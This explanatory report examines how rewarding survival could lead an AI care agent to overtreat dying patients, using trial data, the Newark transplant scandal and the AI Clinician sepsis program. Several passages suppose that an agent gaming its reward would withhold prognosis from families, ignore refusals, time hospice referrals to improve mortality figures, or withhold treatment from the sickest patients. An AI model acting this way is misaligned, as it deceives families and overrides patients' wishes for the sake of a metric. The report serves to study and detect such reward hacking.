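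| Order on the form | Patients | Entered intensive care | Received CPR, a ventilator, dialysis or drugs to support blood pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort measures only | 401 | 31% | 14% |
| Limited treatment | 761 | 46% | 20% |
| Full treatment | 656 | 62% | – |

Of the patients with orders limiting treatment, 38% received intensive care that appeared to conflict with those orders. Conflicts were more common after an injury. Among patients with comfort-only orders, 45% of those admitted for trauma received conflicting care, compared with 27% of those admitted for other reasons. This may be because emergency staff had little time to look for a form, and because some injuries are easy to treat.

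The 38% overestimates unwanted treatment. Robert Lee, who led the study, said in UW Medicine's *Signed orders help patients avoid unwanted ICU care* that such care is not always inappropriate, because patients and families change their minds. But he attributed many of the cases to system failures, such as forms missing from electronic records. The study also left out people whose orders had kept them out of hospital.

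An agent with access to the form could prevent some of these failures. But an agent trained to imitate the hospitals' decisions would learn to depart from the order in nearly four in ten cases, without learning which patients had changed their minds.

### Patients who want everything tried

More than a third of the people in the POLST study (656 of 1,818) had orders for full treatment. Of these, 38% did not enter intensive care during their last hospital stay. Some may not have needed it, so this figure does not measure undertreatment. Researchers have rarely counted how often patients near death fail to get treatment they asked for.

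In SUPPORT, researchers recorded CPR preferences for 2,636 patients with life-threatening illnesses, in some cases through surrogates. Nearly a third preferred to forgo CPR, so a doctor who assumed that any one of these patients would decline it would usually have been wrong.

Very old patients can also value their lives more than others expect. Tsevat and colleagues (1998) asked 414 hospital patients aged 80 or over how much time they would give up to live in excellent health. About 41% would not give up any. On average, the patients valued a year in their current health the same as 9.7 months in excellent health. Their surrogates expected them to give up more time than they would.

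Mrs. K.'s invented score of 2 out of 10 in intensive care is far below that average. An agent designed around patients like her would serve many other people her age badly.

### States that patients call worse than death

In 2015 and 2016, Emily Rubin and two colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania interviewed 180 hospital patients aged 60 or over with advanced cancer, heart failure or lung disease. The patients rated different states of health on a five-point scale from "worse than death" to "much better than death", which is close to asking where their zero point lies.

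*What's worse than death?* (Advisory Board, 2016) reports that about 70% of respondents rated incontinence, reliance on a breathing machine and being unable to leave bed as equal to or worse than death. About 60% said this of constant confusion, 55% of needing a feeding tube, and just over half of needing care around the clock. Fewer than 15% said it of using a wheelchair, having constant moderate pain or being confined to the home (Albert, 2016, *Worse than death?*).

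A wellbeing score based mainly on pain would miss most of what these patients feared. A single zero point would not suit all of them either, because if developers counted every day on a breathing machine as a loss, they would contradict the answers of about 30% of the patients.

In *What Do Hospitalized Patients Say Would Be Worse Than Death?*, published by the behavioral economics center CHIBE, Rubin warns against taking the patients' answers literally. Most of the patients were not living in the conditions they rated, and people often adapt to things they once thought intolerable. Asking about one condition at a time also makes it seem more important than it might be in practice. Patients may also have differed in whether they imagined incontinence alone or as part of a general decline.

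The answers also don't include how long a condition would last. A patient who would rather die than depend on a ventilator permanently might accept one for three days to get through pneumonia. An agent should not take the survey answer as a refusal of short-term ventilation.

### Whether palliative care shortens life

An agent rewarded for survival has no reason to oppose care that doesn't shorten life. In the earlier example, Mrs. K. would live 60 days in intensive care at a wellbeing of 2, or 20 days in hospice at 5. If she lived more than 24 days in hospice, her total there would exceed the 120 from intensive care, and an agent that added up daily wellbeing would choose hospice without any change to the zero point. An agent's incentive to overtreat therefore depends on how much sooner a patient would die with comfort care.

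The best-known trial suggests that palliative care might even lengthen life. Temel and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned 151 people newly diagnosed with advanced lung cancer to ordinary cancer treatment, with or without early palliative care. After 12 weeks, patients who saw the palliative team reported better quality of life and less depression. Fewer received aggressive treatment near death (33%, against 54% in the other group), yet their median survival was longer (11.6 months, against 8.9).

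The trial took place at one hospital, and survival was not its main outcome. Most later trials have not confirmed the survival benefit. Bakitas and colleagues (2015) compared starting palliative care at once with starting it three months later in 207 people with advanced cancer. After a year, 63% of the early group and 48% of the delayed group were alive, but survival over the whole follow-up did not differ significantly. A Danish trial of 297 patients by Groenvold and colleagues (2017) found no clear benefit for survival or quality of life.

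Reviews that combine the trials found similar results. Kavalieratos and colleagues (2016) covered 43 trials of palliative care, only some of which measured survival. They estimated a hazard ratio of 0.90, meaning the death rate at any given time was about 10% lower with palliative care. The confidence interval, the range of values reasonably consistent with the data, was 0.69 to 1.17, so palliative care could have lowered the death rate substantially, left it unchanged or raised it modestly. A Cochrane review of early palliative care in cancer (Haun and colleagues, 2017) estimated a ratio of 0.85, with an even wider confidence interval.

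Hoerger and colleagues (2019) found longer survival when they pooled three trials of outpatient palliative care. After a year, 56% of the palliative care patients were alive, compared with 42% of the others. But three trials are few, and the broader reviews do not show the same advantage. There is little sign that palliative care shortens life, and its effect on comfort is better established than any gain in survival.

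Most of these patients had cancer, but Mrs. K. has heart failure. The trial closest to her case is by Rogers and colleagues (2017), who tested adding palliative care to usual treatment in 150 people with advanced heart failure. Quality of life improved, and mortality did not change.

In all these trials, patients could continue their other treatment. The results therefore suggest that an agent rewarded for survival would lose no reward by referring Mrs. K. to a palliative team while she kept taking her heart drug. They don't show what would happen if she stopped taking it.

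### Survival in hospice

Hospice usually means giving up other treatment. Researchers can hardly assign patients to it at random, so they have to compare people who chose it with people who did not.

Connor and colleagues (2007) did this with Medicare records for 4,493 people who had heart failure or one of five cancers. Those who used hospice lived 29 days longer on average than those who did not. The difference was 81 days for heart failure (402 against 321), but it was not significant for breast or prostate cancer. Connor worked for the hospices' national association.

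A selection effect can produce such a result. Suppose hospice has no effect on survival, and half of a group of patients will die within a month and the other half after six months. If patients enrol in hospice only after the first month, every hospice patient will live for six months. Those who never enrol will have shorter average survival, because they include all the early deaths. Connor and colleagues also included only people who died within three years, which left out anyone whom further treatment had kept alive longer.

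Selection can also make comfort care look dangerous, because doctors often refer patients to it when they are already dying. Sullivan and colleagues (2019) studied 23,154 US veterans with advanced lung cancer. Patients who began palliative care within 30 days of diagnosis died at about twice the rate of patients who had none, while those who began it between one month and one year after diagnosis died at about half the rate of patients who had none. This is probably because the sickest patients received palliative care first and those who received it later had already survived longer, since the same kind of care is unlikely to double the risk of death in one month and halve it in the next.

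An agent trained on such records could learn that referring patients to hospice later makes them live longer. It would then delay referral even if hospice had no effect on how long they lived.

### What refusing dialysis or a ventilator costs

Going without life-sustaining treatment can shorten life, but by less than people expect. Montez-Rath and colleagues (2024) used the records of 20,440 older US veterans with kidney failure to imitate a randomized trial of dialysis. Over three years, patients who started dialysis at once lived about 78 days longer than patients who never started it, but spent 15 fewer days at home. They lived nine days longer than patients who continued medical treatment and could start dialysis later, and spent about 14 fewer days at home.

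An agent rewarded for days alive would recommend dialysis to these patients, while one rewarded for days at home would advise against it. The study is only a rough guide for Mrs. K., who is in intensive care with severe heart failure and failing kidneys. In an earlier British study of people over 75, Murtagh and colleagues (2007) found that dialysis patients generally lived longer, but the advantage disappeared among those with several other serious illnesses, especially heart disease.

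If Mrs. K. can no longer breathe adequately and declines a ventilator, however, she will probably die within days, and the palliative care trials don't suggest otherwise. The research on survival is therefore most reassuring about palliative care, which an agent had little reason to resist. It doesn't show that patients can refuse a ventilator without shortening their lives, and in the earlier example the agent loses 110 points for such a refusal.

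### Attempts to reduce overtreatment

Informing doctors about a patient's prognosis and wishes has had little effect. In SUPPORT's second phase, doctors in the intervention group received forecasts of each patient's survival and of how well CPR might work. A trained nurse talked with patients, families and staff about what the patients wanted. The trial included 4,804 patients, and none of its five main outcomes improved. About 40% of patients in the intervention group discussed CPR with a doctor, compared with 37% in the control group.

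*Ineffectiveness of the SUPPORT Intervention* considers eleven possible explanations. For example, doctors may have ignored the nurses too readily, or the help may have come too late in each illness. A more fundamental criticism is that better decisions by individual patients may not change how a hospital treats dying people. If so, a care agent that recorded Mrs. K.'s wishes perfectly might still not change her treatment.

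*Impact of a prospective feedback loop aimed at reducing non-beneficial treatments* (White, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) tested simpler alerts with 14 clinical teams in three hospitals in Queensland, Australia. Nurses used two checklists to identify patients aged 75 or over who might be near death. Each hospital first recorded usual care, then switched to alerts at a randomly chosen time, a design called a stepped-wedge trial. Teams saw a flag in the patient's record or on a ward display, and could get the details by email. The alerts did not measurably change the main outcome, the share of patients who entered intensive care.

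That result is less informative than it looks because so few patients entered intensive care. The researchers had expected 20% to do so under usual care, based on Carter and colleagues' study of people who had died, but only 1.5% did. With so few admissions, the trial would not have detected a two-thirds fall in the odds of entering intensive care, or a doubling. Studies of people who have died can therefore be misleading when used to plan care for living patients.

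The trial's other outcomes were no more encouraging. Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of a prospective feedback loop on care review activities*, reported that in two of the three hospitals, staff reviewed patients' care directives less often once the alerts began, by 8 and 14 percentage points. Referrals to palliative care hardly changed. Patients returned to hospital less often, but White and colleagues could not tell whether this was due to better planning or to more of the sickest patients having died. Deaths in hospital rose by 7 percentage points during the alert phase, but adjusting for the time of year reduced the difference to 3 points, which was no longer statistically clear.

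The alerts had obvious weaknesses. Nurses screened records only twice a week, so doctors had often decided on treatment before the email arrived. For two teams, one of the checklists flagged more than 95% of patients. According to the trial protocol, *A stepped-wedge randomised-controlled trial assessing the implementation, impact and costs* (Lee, Farrington and colleagues, 2020), the designers also chose not to question the doctors' judgment. An agent could deliver such alerts sooner, but staff might just learn to ignore them if they came more often.

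More persistent prompts to clinicians have worked better. *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested a program at nine cancer clinics with 20,506 patients. The program flagged anyone with at least a 10% predicted risk of dying within 180 days. Clinicians received weekly lists of upcoming visits with these patients, comparisons with their colleagues, and, unless they opted out, a text message on the morning of each visit. They recorded a conversation about the patient's goals at 13.5% of visits with flagged patients, up from 3.4%.

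Among patients who died, the share who received chemotherapy or similar drugs in their last 14 days fell from 10.4% to 7.5%. Among the flagged patients alone, the fall from 8.3% to 7.2% was not statistically significant. The prompts did not change the share of patients who entered intensive care, died in hospital or used hospice.

About 35% of the flagged patients had died by the end of the study. A flag like this is a reason to ask patients what they want, but it is a poor substitute for their answer. Asking does little harm to patients who are not about to die, whereas an agent that limited treatment because of the flag could shorten many of their lives.

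The prompts also saved money. *Spending Analysis of Machine Learning-Based Communication Nudges in Oncology* (Patel, Heintz and colleagues, 2024) found that, after adjustment, spending over the last six months of life was $13,747 lower for each patient who died in the intervention group. With 957 such deaths, the total saving was about $13 million. Nearly 60% of it came from cancer drugs, and most of the rest came from office visits and other treatments such as radiotherapy. Spending on hospital care and hospice did not change.

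It is unclear how much of the saving came from conversations. Ravi Parikh, one of the researchers, told Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, that Covid-19 and other changes during the study might explain part of the saving. Savings also appeared among patients with no recorded conversation. The two papers also classify the patients differently. The spending analysis labels all 1,187 patients who died as high-risk, while Manz and colleagues put only 877 of 1,188 in that group.

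*Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer*, a later trial with 4,450 cancer patients, found that prompting both clinicians and patients only marginally increased recorded conversations.

Involving palliative care staff directly may reduce hospital treatment more than prompts do. In the Dutch regional study, 14.8% of the 210 people who received integrated palliative care had a marker of potentially inappropriate treatment, compared with 28.3% of similar people who did not receive it. But the study was not randomized, and people who accept palliative care may already want less treatment.

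An insurer could value the Dutch programme or the American prompts for their savings alone, whatever the patients wanted. Manz and colleagues did not measure quality of life or ask whether the patients who went without late chemotherapy had wanted it.

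## What hospitals and devices do when survival is the target

Insurers save money when dying patients get less treatment. Some hospital departments have had the opposite incentive, because regulators judge them by how many patients are still alive on a set date. Their behaviour partly tests whether a survival target is enough to distort care, although their staff also had professional duties and could be sued. The defibrillator in Mrs. K.'s chest, which its makers designed to keep her alive, has no such restraints.

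### The one-year rule for transplants

CMS's *Medicare Program; Hospital Conditions of Participation* (2007) made patient survival a condition for renewing Medicare's approval of a transplant program. In 2004, federal auditors had asked for continuing standards of this kind. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), CMS reviewed how many patients were alive and how many transplanted organs still worked a year after surgery. It took the figures from the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, which publishes them every six months.

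CMS compared each program's deaths with the number expected for patients like its own. By 2019, a program failed only if its deaths exceeded the expected number by more than three, were more than 1.85 times that number, and were unlikely to be due to chance. Suppose the expected number is three. The program passes with six deaths but fails with seven. If the seventh patient dies the day after the first anniversary of the transplant, that death doesn't count and the program passes.

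According to ProPublica's *Audio Shows Hospital Kept Vegetative Patient on Life Support* (October 2019), more than 20 transplant programs had lost Medicare funding in the previous decade after CMS found deficiencies, and most of them closed. Another 40 signed systems improvement agreements, which let a program keep its funding while outside reviewers supervise it. Each agreement costs the hospital at least $2 million.

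### Newark Beth Israel

Darryl Young, 61, received a heart transplant at Newark Beth Israel Medical Center in New Jersey on 21 September 2018. He suffered brain damage and never woke up. The hospital transplanted 38 hearts that year. Six of the other patients died within a year of surgery, which put its survival rate at 84.2%, compared with 91.5% nationally. If Young had also died within a year, the rate would have fallen to 81.6%.

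ProPublica obtained recordings of the transplant team's meetings. In April 2019, the program's director, Mark Zucker, said of Young, "Need to keep him alive till June 30 at a minimum." June 30 was the date of the registry's next report. Zucker also cautioned the team against offering Young's family palliative care before the anniversary in September. He called this "very unethical," but argued that future patients would suffer if regulators penalized the program.

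When a colleague asked whether the family had asked to stop treatment, Zucker said the team had not refused anything they asked for and added, "We just haven't raised withdrawing it." Young's sister Andrea, who had legal authority to decide for him, said she had to ask for every meeting. A doctor first asked about her wishes for his care in July, ten months after the operation. They talked for about ten minutes, without discussing his prognosis in detail or mentioning a DNR order.

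CMS inspectors later confirmed part of her account. ProPublica's *Federal Regulators* describes their December 2019 reports, in which they found that doctors had recorded Young's prognosis in his notes as "not great" in March and "poor" in June. The inspectors found no evidence that anyone had told his next of kin. The hospital disagreed and said its records showed repeated conversations with the family about his condition and treatment options. CMS also declared that the program had put patients in "immediate jeopardy", its most serious finding, but mainly because staff had repeatedly failed to correct the causes of surgical mistakes.

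It is hard to know what Andrea Young would have chosen if the doctors had told her more. She told ProPublica she wasn't ready to have the ventilator removed, though she was considering a DNR order. Her brother died in September 2022, almost four years after the transplant, ProPublica reported when she sued the hospital for malpractice.

The timing closely fits the one-year survival target. Three days before the anniversary, staff told her that her brother was stable enough to consider a long-term care facility. Another heart patient, Yosry Awad, stayed in hospital over a holiday weekend, though three people familiar with his case said he had no medical need to. According to his record, he would remain "to hit his one year anniversary". Awad was grateful for his heart and thought the hospital had kept him because of his blood pressure.

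Payment per treatment doesn't explain these decisions well. The hospital would not bill insurers until Young left, so it was absorbing the cost until then, and administrators kept asking why he was still in a bed. An older estimate puts a day in intensive care at about $3,000. At that rate, the five months from the April meeting to the anniversary would cost roughly $450,000, much less than a systems improvement agreement would.

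Andrey Jurtschenko also suffered brain damage during a heart transplant at Newark, in April 2018, but his family did request a DNR order. In ProPublica's *The Family Wanted a Do Not Resuscitate Order. The Doctors Didn't*, his children say that they asked three weeks after the transplant and that the surgeon told them it was too early. They obtained the order in June, after his daughter refused to leave the hospital without it. His son says that Zucker then told him, "So, you're giving up on him." By contrast, the rehabilitation facility had asked the family about resuscitation within days of his arrival.

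The surgeon's advice had some basis, since Jurtschenko did regain consciousness and could eventually hold short conversations. He died that October, and the hospital says the later date of the DNR order did not affect his outcome. ProPublica could not establish how much the survival rate influenced the surgeon. But three former employees said the team often delayed or discouraged DNR orders before important reporting dates. Zucker also said on a recording that a DNR order for Young at a rehabilitation facility would be "a problem for us".

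In the earlier calculation, a DNR order lowered an agent's score by only 2.4 points, which suggested that an agent might not resist one. The Newark team seems to have resisted anyway. One more death could have brought an investigation, so even a small chance of postponing that death through resuscitation was worth having. An agent scored separately on each patient faces no such threshold. But if its operator earned a bonus for one-year survival and trained the agent to win it, the agent would have the same reason to keep a patient alive until day 365.

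Newark is strong evidence that a survival target can change what professionals tell a family, even when they believe they are acting wrongly. An agent could learn from its rewards to withhold the same information, without anyone planning it. It would also lack some of the restraints at Newark. A few staff members there suggested a meeting with Young's family to discuss hospice, and someone gave the recordings to reporters, although the hospital's compliance hotline received no complaints about transplant patients. But an operator can log everything an agent tells a family, which would make an omission easier to find than it was at Newark.

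### Why Medicare dropped the rule

Newark was one hospital, and leaked recordings revealed its doctors' conduct. David Weill, a former director of Stanford's heart and lung transplant program, told ProPublica that every transplant doctor in America keeps an eye on the one-year date. His remark suggests the temptation is common, but it doesn't show how often doctors give in to it.

Eleven years after the rule began, The Hospitalist reported that one-year survival among transplant patients had risen nationally. Part of that rise could have come from transplant programs choosing healthier patients. Suppose 80 patients each have a 5% risk of dying within a year and 20 have a 25% risk. If surgeons operate on all of them, about nine die and survival is 91%. If they turn away the 20 sicker patients, survival rises to 95%, but 15 people who would have survived the year with a new organ don't get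 one. Risk adjustment should remove most of the benefit of refusing sick patients, but only if it captures how sick they are and programs trust it.

In a study of 203 kidney transplant programs, Schold and colleagues (2013) found that volume fell by about 22 transplants on average at programs with a poor evaluation, while it rose by about 8 at the others. Some of that fall may have been desirable, if the programs were unsafe, or may have come from patients going elsewhere.

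CMS explained in the Federal Register (2019) why it would no longer require transplant programs to meet survival standards to renew their approval. It expected that more people on waiting lists would get transplants, programs would discard fewer usable organs, and administrative work would decrease. Most commenters agreed, including major organizations of surgeons and patients. Opponents feared that CMS would be slower to notice dangerous programs. Some supporters would have preferred better measures, such as longer-term survival and deaths on the waiting list.

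None of these reasons concerned doctors keeping patients alive until a deadline. CMS published the decision the month before ProPublica's story. New programs still have to meet the survival standards, and the registry still publishes every program's results, so hospitals have lost only one of their reasons to watch the one-year date.

The refusals also suggest that a care agent might respond to a survival target by avoiding the sickest patients instead of overtreating them. It could do so only if it had some influence over who enrolled. An agent assigned to Mrs. K. after her admission could change only her treatment.

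### Deaths after day 30

Survival after surgery is usually measured at 30 days. A nurse practitioner with more than two decades in open-heart care told ProPublica that in several cardiac wards, staff discouraged families from stopping life support or requesting a do-not-resuscitate order before day 30. If many hospitals did this, deaths should jump soon after day 30. Researchers have looked for such a jump, with mixed results.

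Maxwell, Wong and colleagues (2014) examined 595,089 admissions for major heart surgery in the United States from 2005 to 2009. They estimated the risk of dying on each day after surgery among patients still alive and in hospital, then used a statistical method that detects changes in a trend without requiring their dates in advance. They found a change at day 6, when routine recoveries separate from complicated ones, and an abrupt increase in risk at day 30. The second date is uncertain, with a confidence interval from day 20 to day 35. The increase might simply reflect discharges. If hospitals tend to discharge their more stable long-stay patients around the end of the first month, those who remain will be sicker. In *Treat the patient or the data point?*, Maxwell said of the team's explanations that "we have only proven the pattern".

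Two later studies found no jump in deaths immediately after day 30. Hua and colleagues (2017) studied heart bypass patients in Massachusetts and New York, where hospitals' death rates are public. *Using a National Representative Sample to Evaluate the Integrity* (Qiu, Freundlich and colleagues, 2019) covered about 1.7 million surgical admissions at 158 American hospitals. It compared deaths on days 26 to 30 with deaths on days 31 to 35 at each hospital and found no statistically significant increase at any of them.

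That result is weaker than it sounds. Qiu and colleagues ran so many tests that they counted an increase only if its p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance, was 0.00029 or less. Their description suggests that each test compared five daily death rates with five others. If so, no hospital's increase could have met that threshold, because the smallest possible p-value with so few numbers is about 0.008, even if every later day has a higher death rate than every earlier one. Their survival curve for all the hospitals together is more useful, and it shows no visible drop around day 30. But it combines every kind of surgery, so a change limited to heart patients might not show, and it leaves out deaths after discharge.

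The incentive to wait also depends on how a measure defines a death. *Appeals on CABG Surgery Measures* (Winkler, Lyzenga and colleagues, 2015) summarizes a dispute over two measures of death after bypass surgery, both endorsed by the National Quality Forum, a US organization that reviews such measures. Medicare's version counts deaths from any cause within 30 days of the operation (National Quality Forum, *Measure Worksheet 2558*). The Society of Thoracic Surgeons' version also counts any later death before the patient leaves hospital.

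| When and where the patient dies | Medicare's measure | Surgeons' society's measure |
|---|---|---|
| Day 20, anywhere | Counts | Counts |
| Day 40, still in hospital | Does not count | Counts |
| Day 40, after moving to a hospice | Does not count | Does not count |

The society argued that its definition leaves no reason to keep a patient alive until day 30 and then stop treatment. This is true if the patient stays in hospital, but a surgeon could improve the figure by keeping the patient alive past day 30 and then transferring them to hospice.

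Eight letters had appealed against the two measures. Toby Campbell, a palliative care doctor in Wisconsin, described a patient with no prospect of a good recovery who moves to comfort care on day 10 and dies the next day with family present. Campbell considered this good surgical care, but both measures count it as a failure. The surgeon Ana Berlin added that surgeons might refuse to operate on people who limit their later treatment. Surgeons could then deny a patient like Mrs. K. an operation she wanted because she had been honest about not wanting dialysis.

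Medicare's developers replied that patients who agree to bypass surgery presumably expect to live for more than 30 days. That assumption is reasonable when they consent, but it doesn't help a patient whose complications have changed what survival would be like.

Surveys of surgeons give the critics some support. In an article attached to the appeals, Schwarze, Brasel and Mosenthal (2014) report that surgeons who worried about published results were more likely to refuse to withdraw life support after an operation, and more likely to decline to operate on patients who wanted limits on treatment. But the surgeons were answering about hypothetical patients, and those who dislike stopping treatment may also worry most about their results.

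Other motives can be at least as strong. In a national survey by Schwarze and colleagues (2012), 63% of surgeons said they would not honour a request to withdraw life support from a patient with serious complications a week after surgery. They were less willing if their own error had caused the complications. In a smaller set of interviews in 2010, surgeons described an unwritten agreement that a patient who accepts an operation also accepts the care that follows.

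An agent would not feel guilty about a mistake or feel that an agreement had been broken, but if it learned from surgeons' decisions, it could copy the behaviour those feelings produce. The null studies are also less reassuring about agents than about surgeons. Surgeons weigh their mortality figures against everything else they care about, including the patient's comfort and the risk that the family will sue. An agent has to weigh such things only if its developers put them into its reward or its rules.

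### Patients already in hospice

Medicare also publishes 30-day death rates for patients admitted with conditions such as heart failure and pneumonia. It leaves out patients who were enrolled in Medicare hospice during the previous year or who enrol on the first day of the stay. Without this exclusion, hospitals would have a reason to turn away hospice patients who needed a short admission, for example to control pain.

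Because of the exclusion, the date a patient enters hospice can change a hospital's death rate. Suppose a hospital admits 200 people with heart failure and 20 die within 30 days, a rate of 10%. If five of those 20 had entered hospice on the first day, Medicare would count 15 deaths among 195 patients, or 7.7%. If they had entered on the third day and died on the same dates, the rate would stay at 10%.

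Because Medicare adjusts for how sick patients are, the hospital benefits only from excluding those who are more likely to die than the formula predicts. If the formula gives a patient a 40% risk of dying but the staff can see that she is dying, excluding her removes one death from the hospital's count and only 0.4 from the expected number.

An agent trained to lower this rate would therefore have a reason to press hospice on very sick patients the day they arrived, including some who wanted treatment. From the second day, hospice would no longer help the agent's score, and it could improve the score only by keeping the patient alive until day 31. Mrs. K. is already in intensive care, so it would be too late for the agent to exclude her from the rate.

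English hospitals may have responded to a similar feature in a widely used measure that compares actual deaths with expected deaths. The expected number rises when a hospital records that a patient received palliative care. The share of deaths with that code rose sharply between 2006 and 2013, which Qiu and colleagues cite as an example of hospitals adjusting their data. Some of the increase could also reflect better palliative care or more careful records.

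### Defibrillators in dying patients

Mrs. K.'s defibrillator tracks her heartbeat through a wire in her heart. If the rhythm becomes dangerously fast, the device may first try a burst of rapid pacing, which is usually painless, and then deliver a shock. Patients often compare a shock to a kick in the chest. Dying hearts are prone to these rhythms, and the device shocks again if the rhythm returns.

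Goldstein and colleagues (2004) interviewed the next of kin of 100 people who had died with a defibrillator. Only 27 remembered a clinician discussing whether to turn it off, and most of those discussions took place in the last few days of life. Eight of the 100 said the patient had received a shock in the minutes before death.

Relatives can forget a conversation or fail to notice a shock. Kinch Westerdahl and colleagues (2014) avoided that problem by reading the memories of defibrillators removed from 125 people in Sweden after death. They found that 31% of the patients had received a shock in their last 24 hours. About half (52%) had a DNR order, and 65% of those patients (about 42 people, or a third of everyone in the study) still had shocks switched on a day before death. It seems unlikely that so many had chosen this, though some may have, since a patient can refuse chest compressions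 and still accept a shock that works within seconds.

A clinician can turn off an implanted defibrillator's shocks without surgery by reprogramming the device, and can leave its pacemaker function on. In an emergency, a magnet taped over the device suspends the shocks on most models. In a national survey by Goldstein and colleagues (2010), 97% of American hospices admitted patients with defibrillators, but only 10% had a policy on turning them off. More than half had cared for a patient who received a shock in the year before the survey.

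In 2010 the Heart Rhythm Society, a professional body for heart rhythm specialists, published guidance that treats turning off a defibrillator as ethically and legally the same as stopping any other life-sustaining treatment. It advises doctors to raise the subject before they implant the device and again as the patient's health declines. Under the guidance, a clinician who objects to turning the device off should find a colleague who will. American guidelines from 2017 repeat the advice to discuss turning off the shocks with patients near the end of life.

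No one profits from these shocks, because the hospital and manufacturer are paid when the patient receives the device. Fear of lawsuits and discomfort at seeming to cause a death may explain why some doctors avoid the conversation, but the device will keep delivering shocks even if everyone involved would rather it stopped. An agent that controlled a treatment could also continue it if a refusal never reached the agent in a usable form.

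### Ignoring a wish and resisting it

Mrs. K.'s defibrillator continues to deliver shocks despite her DNR order because nothing connects the order in her chart to the device in her chest. The shocks stop once a clinician reprograms the device, which does nothing to delay or undo the change. Members of the Newark team, by contrast, could understand a family's wishes and, according to former employees, used that understanding to put off DNR orders.

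The two problems need different remedies. If an agent ignores refusals, developers can give it access to the right forms and make a DNR order trigger a question about the defibrillator. If the agent resists refusals, better access could make the problem worse, because the agent could identify patients who were about to refuse and start persuading them sooner.

An agent rewarded for survival might learn not to look for refusals of treatment, which can be hard to distinguish from a simple gap in its data. Developers could test for this by giving it 100 records that contain a refusal and 100 that contain a request for more treatment, then comparing how many of each it misses. If it overlooks 30 of each, it probably just reads records badly. If it overlooks 50 refusals but only 10 requests, its training may have taught it to miss refusals.

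The records would have to match in every way except whether they contain a refusal or a request. If the refusals were in doctors' notes and the requests were in the code-status field, even an agent whose reward didn't depend on the answer would miss more refusals than requests.

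## What treatment programs trained on survival do with dying patients

A program trained only on survival isn't influenced by the other duties that the surgeons and transplant teams have to weigh. If rewarding survival is enough to cause overtreatment, it should appear in the doses the program recommends. Researchers have built such programs mostly for sepsis, and the main studies don't compare the recommendations with what patients wanted.

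### The AI Clinician

The best-known example is the AI Clinician, the 2018 sepsis program that chose doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. It received +100 if a patient survived for 90 days and −100 if the patient died.

Its developers used records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston hospital. They divided up to 72 hours of each record into four-hour steps and assigned each step to one of 750 patient states, grouping together steps with similar vital signs, test results and other measurements. Five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor made 25 treatment combinations. The developers counted how often patients moved from one state to another after each combination, then calculated which combination gave the highest expected return in each state.

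Researchers tested one treatment program trained on survival using 79,073 admissions at 128 hospitals. It would have given vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% for the doctors, and less fluid on average. Death rates were lowest among patients whose doctors had happened to give roughly the doses it recommended.

The higher figure for vasopressors does not by itself show overtreatment. Too much fluid can harm patients, and an early, low dose of a vasopressor might reduce the amount they are given. About 84% of the test patients left hospital alive, so most of the extra doses may have gone to people with good reason to want them.

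This reward would also score Mrs. K.'s case differently than a daily wellbeing score would. Whether she lives for 60 days in intensive care or 20 in hospice, she dies within 90 days and the program receives −100. The extra 40 days add nothing to the reward, and discounting hardly matters because the records are so short. But a treatment that gave her a 1% chance of surviving past day 90 would raise the expected return from −100 to −98. Since the reward includes no penalty for treatment, the program would recommend it however much she disliked it.

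### Patients whose doctors stopped treatment

The developers excluded patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment, because decisions about them were "no longer made aiming to optimize survival". They identified these patients as those who had received vasopressors, were off the drugs by the end of the recorded period, and died within the next 24 hours.

This makes sense for a program meant to learn how to save lives, but it leaves few, if any, examples of a deliberate decision to stop treatment. The program learned how much treatment to give patients whom doctors were still trying to save, but not when to stop.

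Removing these patients can also make continued treatment look more successful than it is. Suppose 100 patients are in the same very poor condition. Doctors stop treating the 30 with the worst prospects, who all die, and 35 of the other 70 survive. If the 30 would have died even with treatment, continuing treatment for everyone would save 35%, for an expected return of −30. Once the developers remove the 30 from the records, survival appears to be 50% and the return 0. Keeping such patients in the records can create the opposite bias, a self-fulfilling forecast that makes the outlook seem too bleak.

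The rule also misses many refusals. If Mrs. K. developed sepsis and had her vasopressor stopped, the developers would probably remove her record. If she declined a ventilator and died while still receiving the drug, her record would stay in the data as a −100. The same would happen to a patient who left for hospice after the recorded period and died on day 20. The program would count both deaths against the earlier doses.

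### Whether the program withheld treatment

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) reported undertreatment in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They rebuilt the method using 5,366 patients from the same Boston database who had all received both fluids and vasopressors. About 40% of these patients died. In one patient whose course they plotted in detail, blood pressure was often below the recommended minimum between hours 20 and 35, yet their version of the program recommended no treatment during that time.

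Critics argue that the program treats an association as a cause. The sickest patients get the most treatment and are also the most likely to die, so treatment and death go together in the records. A program could learn from this to withhold treatment from the people who need it most.

The evaluation method could hide such a mistake. The developers couldn't try the program's doses on patients, so they estimated its results mainly from cases in which doctors had given similar doses, a technique called importance sampling. Suppose 100 severely ill patients all receive vasopressors and 60 die, while 100 milder patients receive none and 10 die. A rule of never giving vasopressors matches the doctors' decisions only for the milder patients. Its estimated survival is therefore 90%, compared with 65% for the doctors, even though it would withhold vasopressors from 100 severely ill people. In the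 original study, giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions the developers built.

The developers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). They objected that their critics had used a different model and a small, selected group of patients, and that one patient is not enough to judge a program by. They agreed that the estimate for giving no drugs rests on the healthiest patients, but denied that their program had the same problem. The program recommended more vasopressors than doctors gave, which would be odd if it had learned to avoid treatment.

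Komorowski and colleagues also noticed that the plotted patient's doctors had tolerated a blood pressure of about 50 for more than ten hours, well below the usual target of 65, with little or no increase in the drug. They call this very unusual, suspect an outside cause, and suggest that the patient perhaps did not belong in the training data. A decision to limit treatment would be one such cause, although neither paper mentions it. If so, the patient used as an example of neglect may have asked for less treatment.

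The reply is less convincing about averages. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are very sick. Doctors give vasopressors to 80 of them and to 90 of the other 900, or 17% of all patients. A program could give vasopressors to only 20 of the very sick patients and 280 of the others, or 30% of all patients. It would use the drugs far more than the doctors do but fail to give them to most of the patients in greatest danger.

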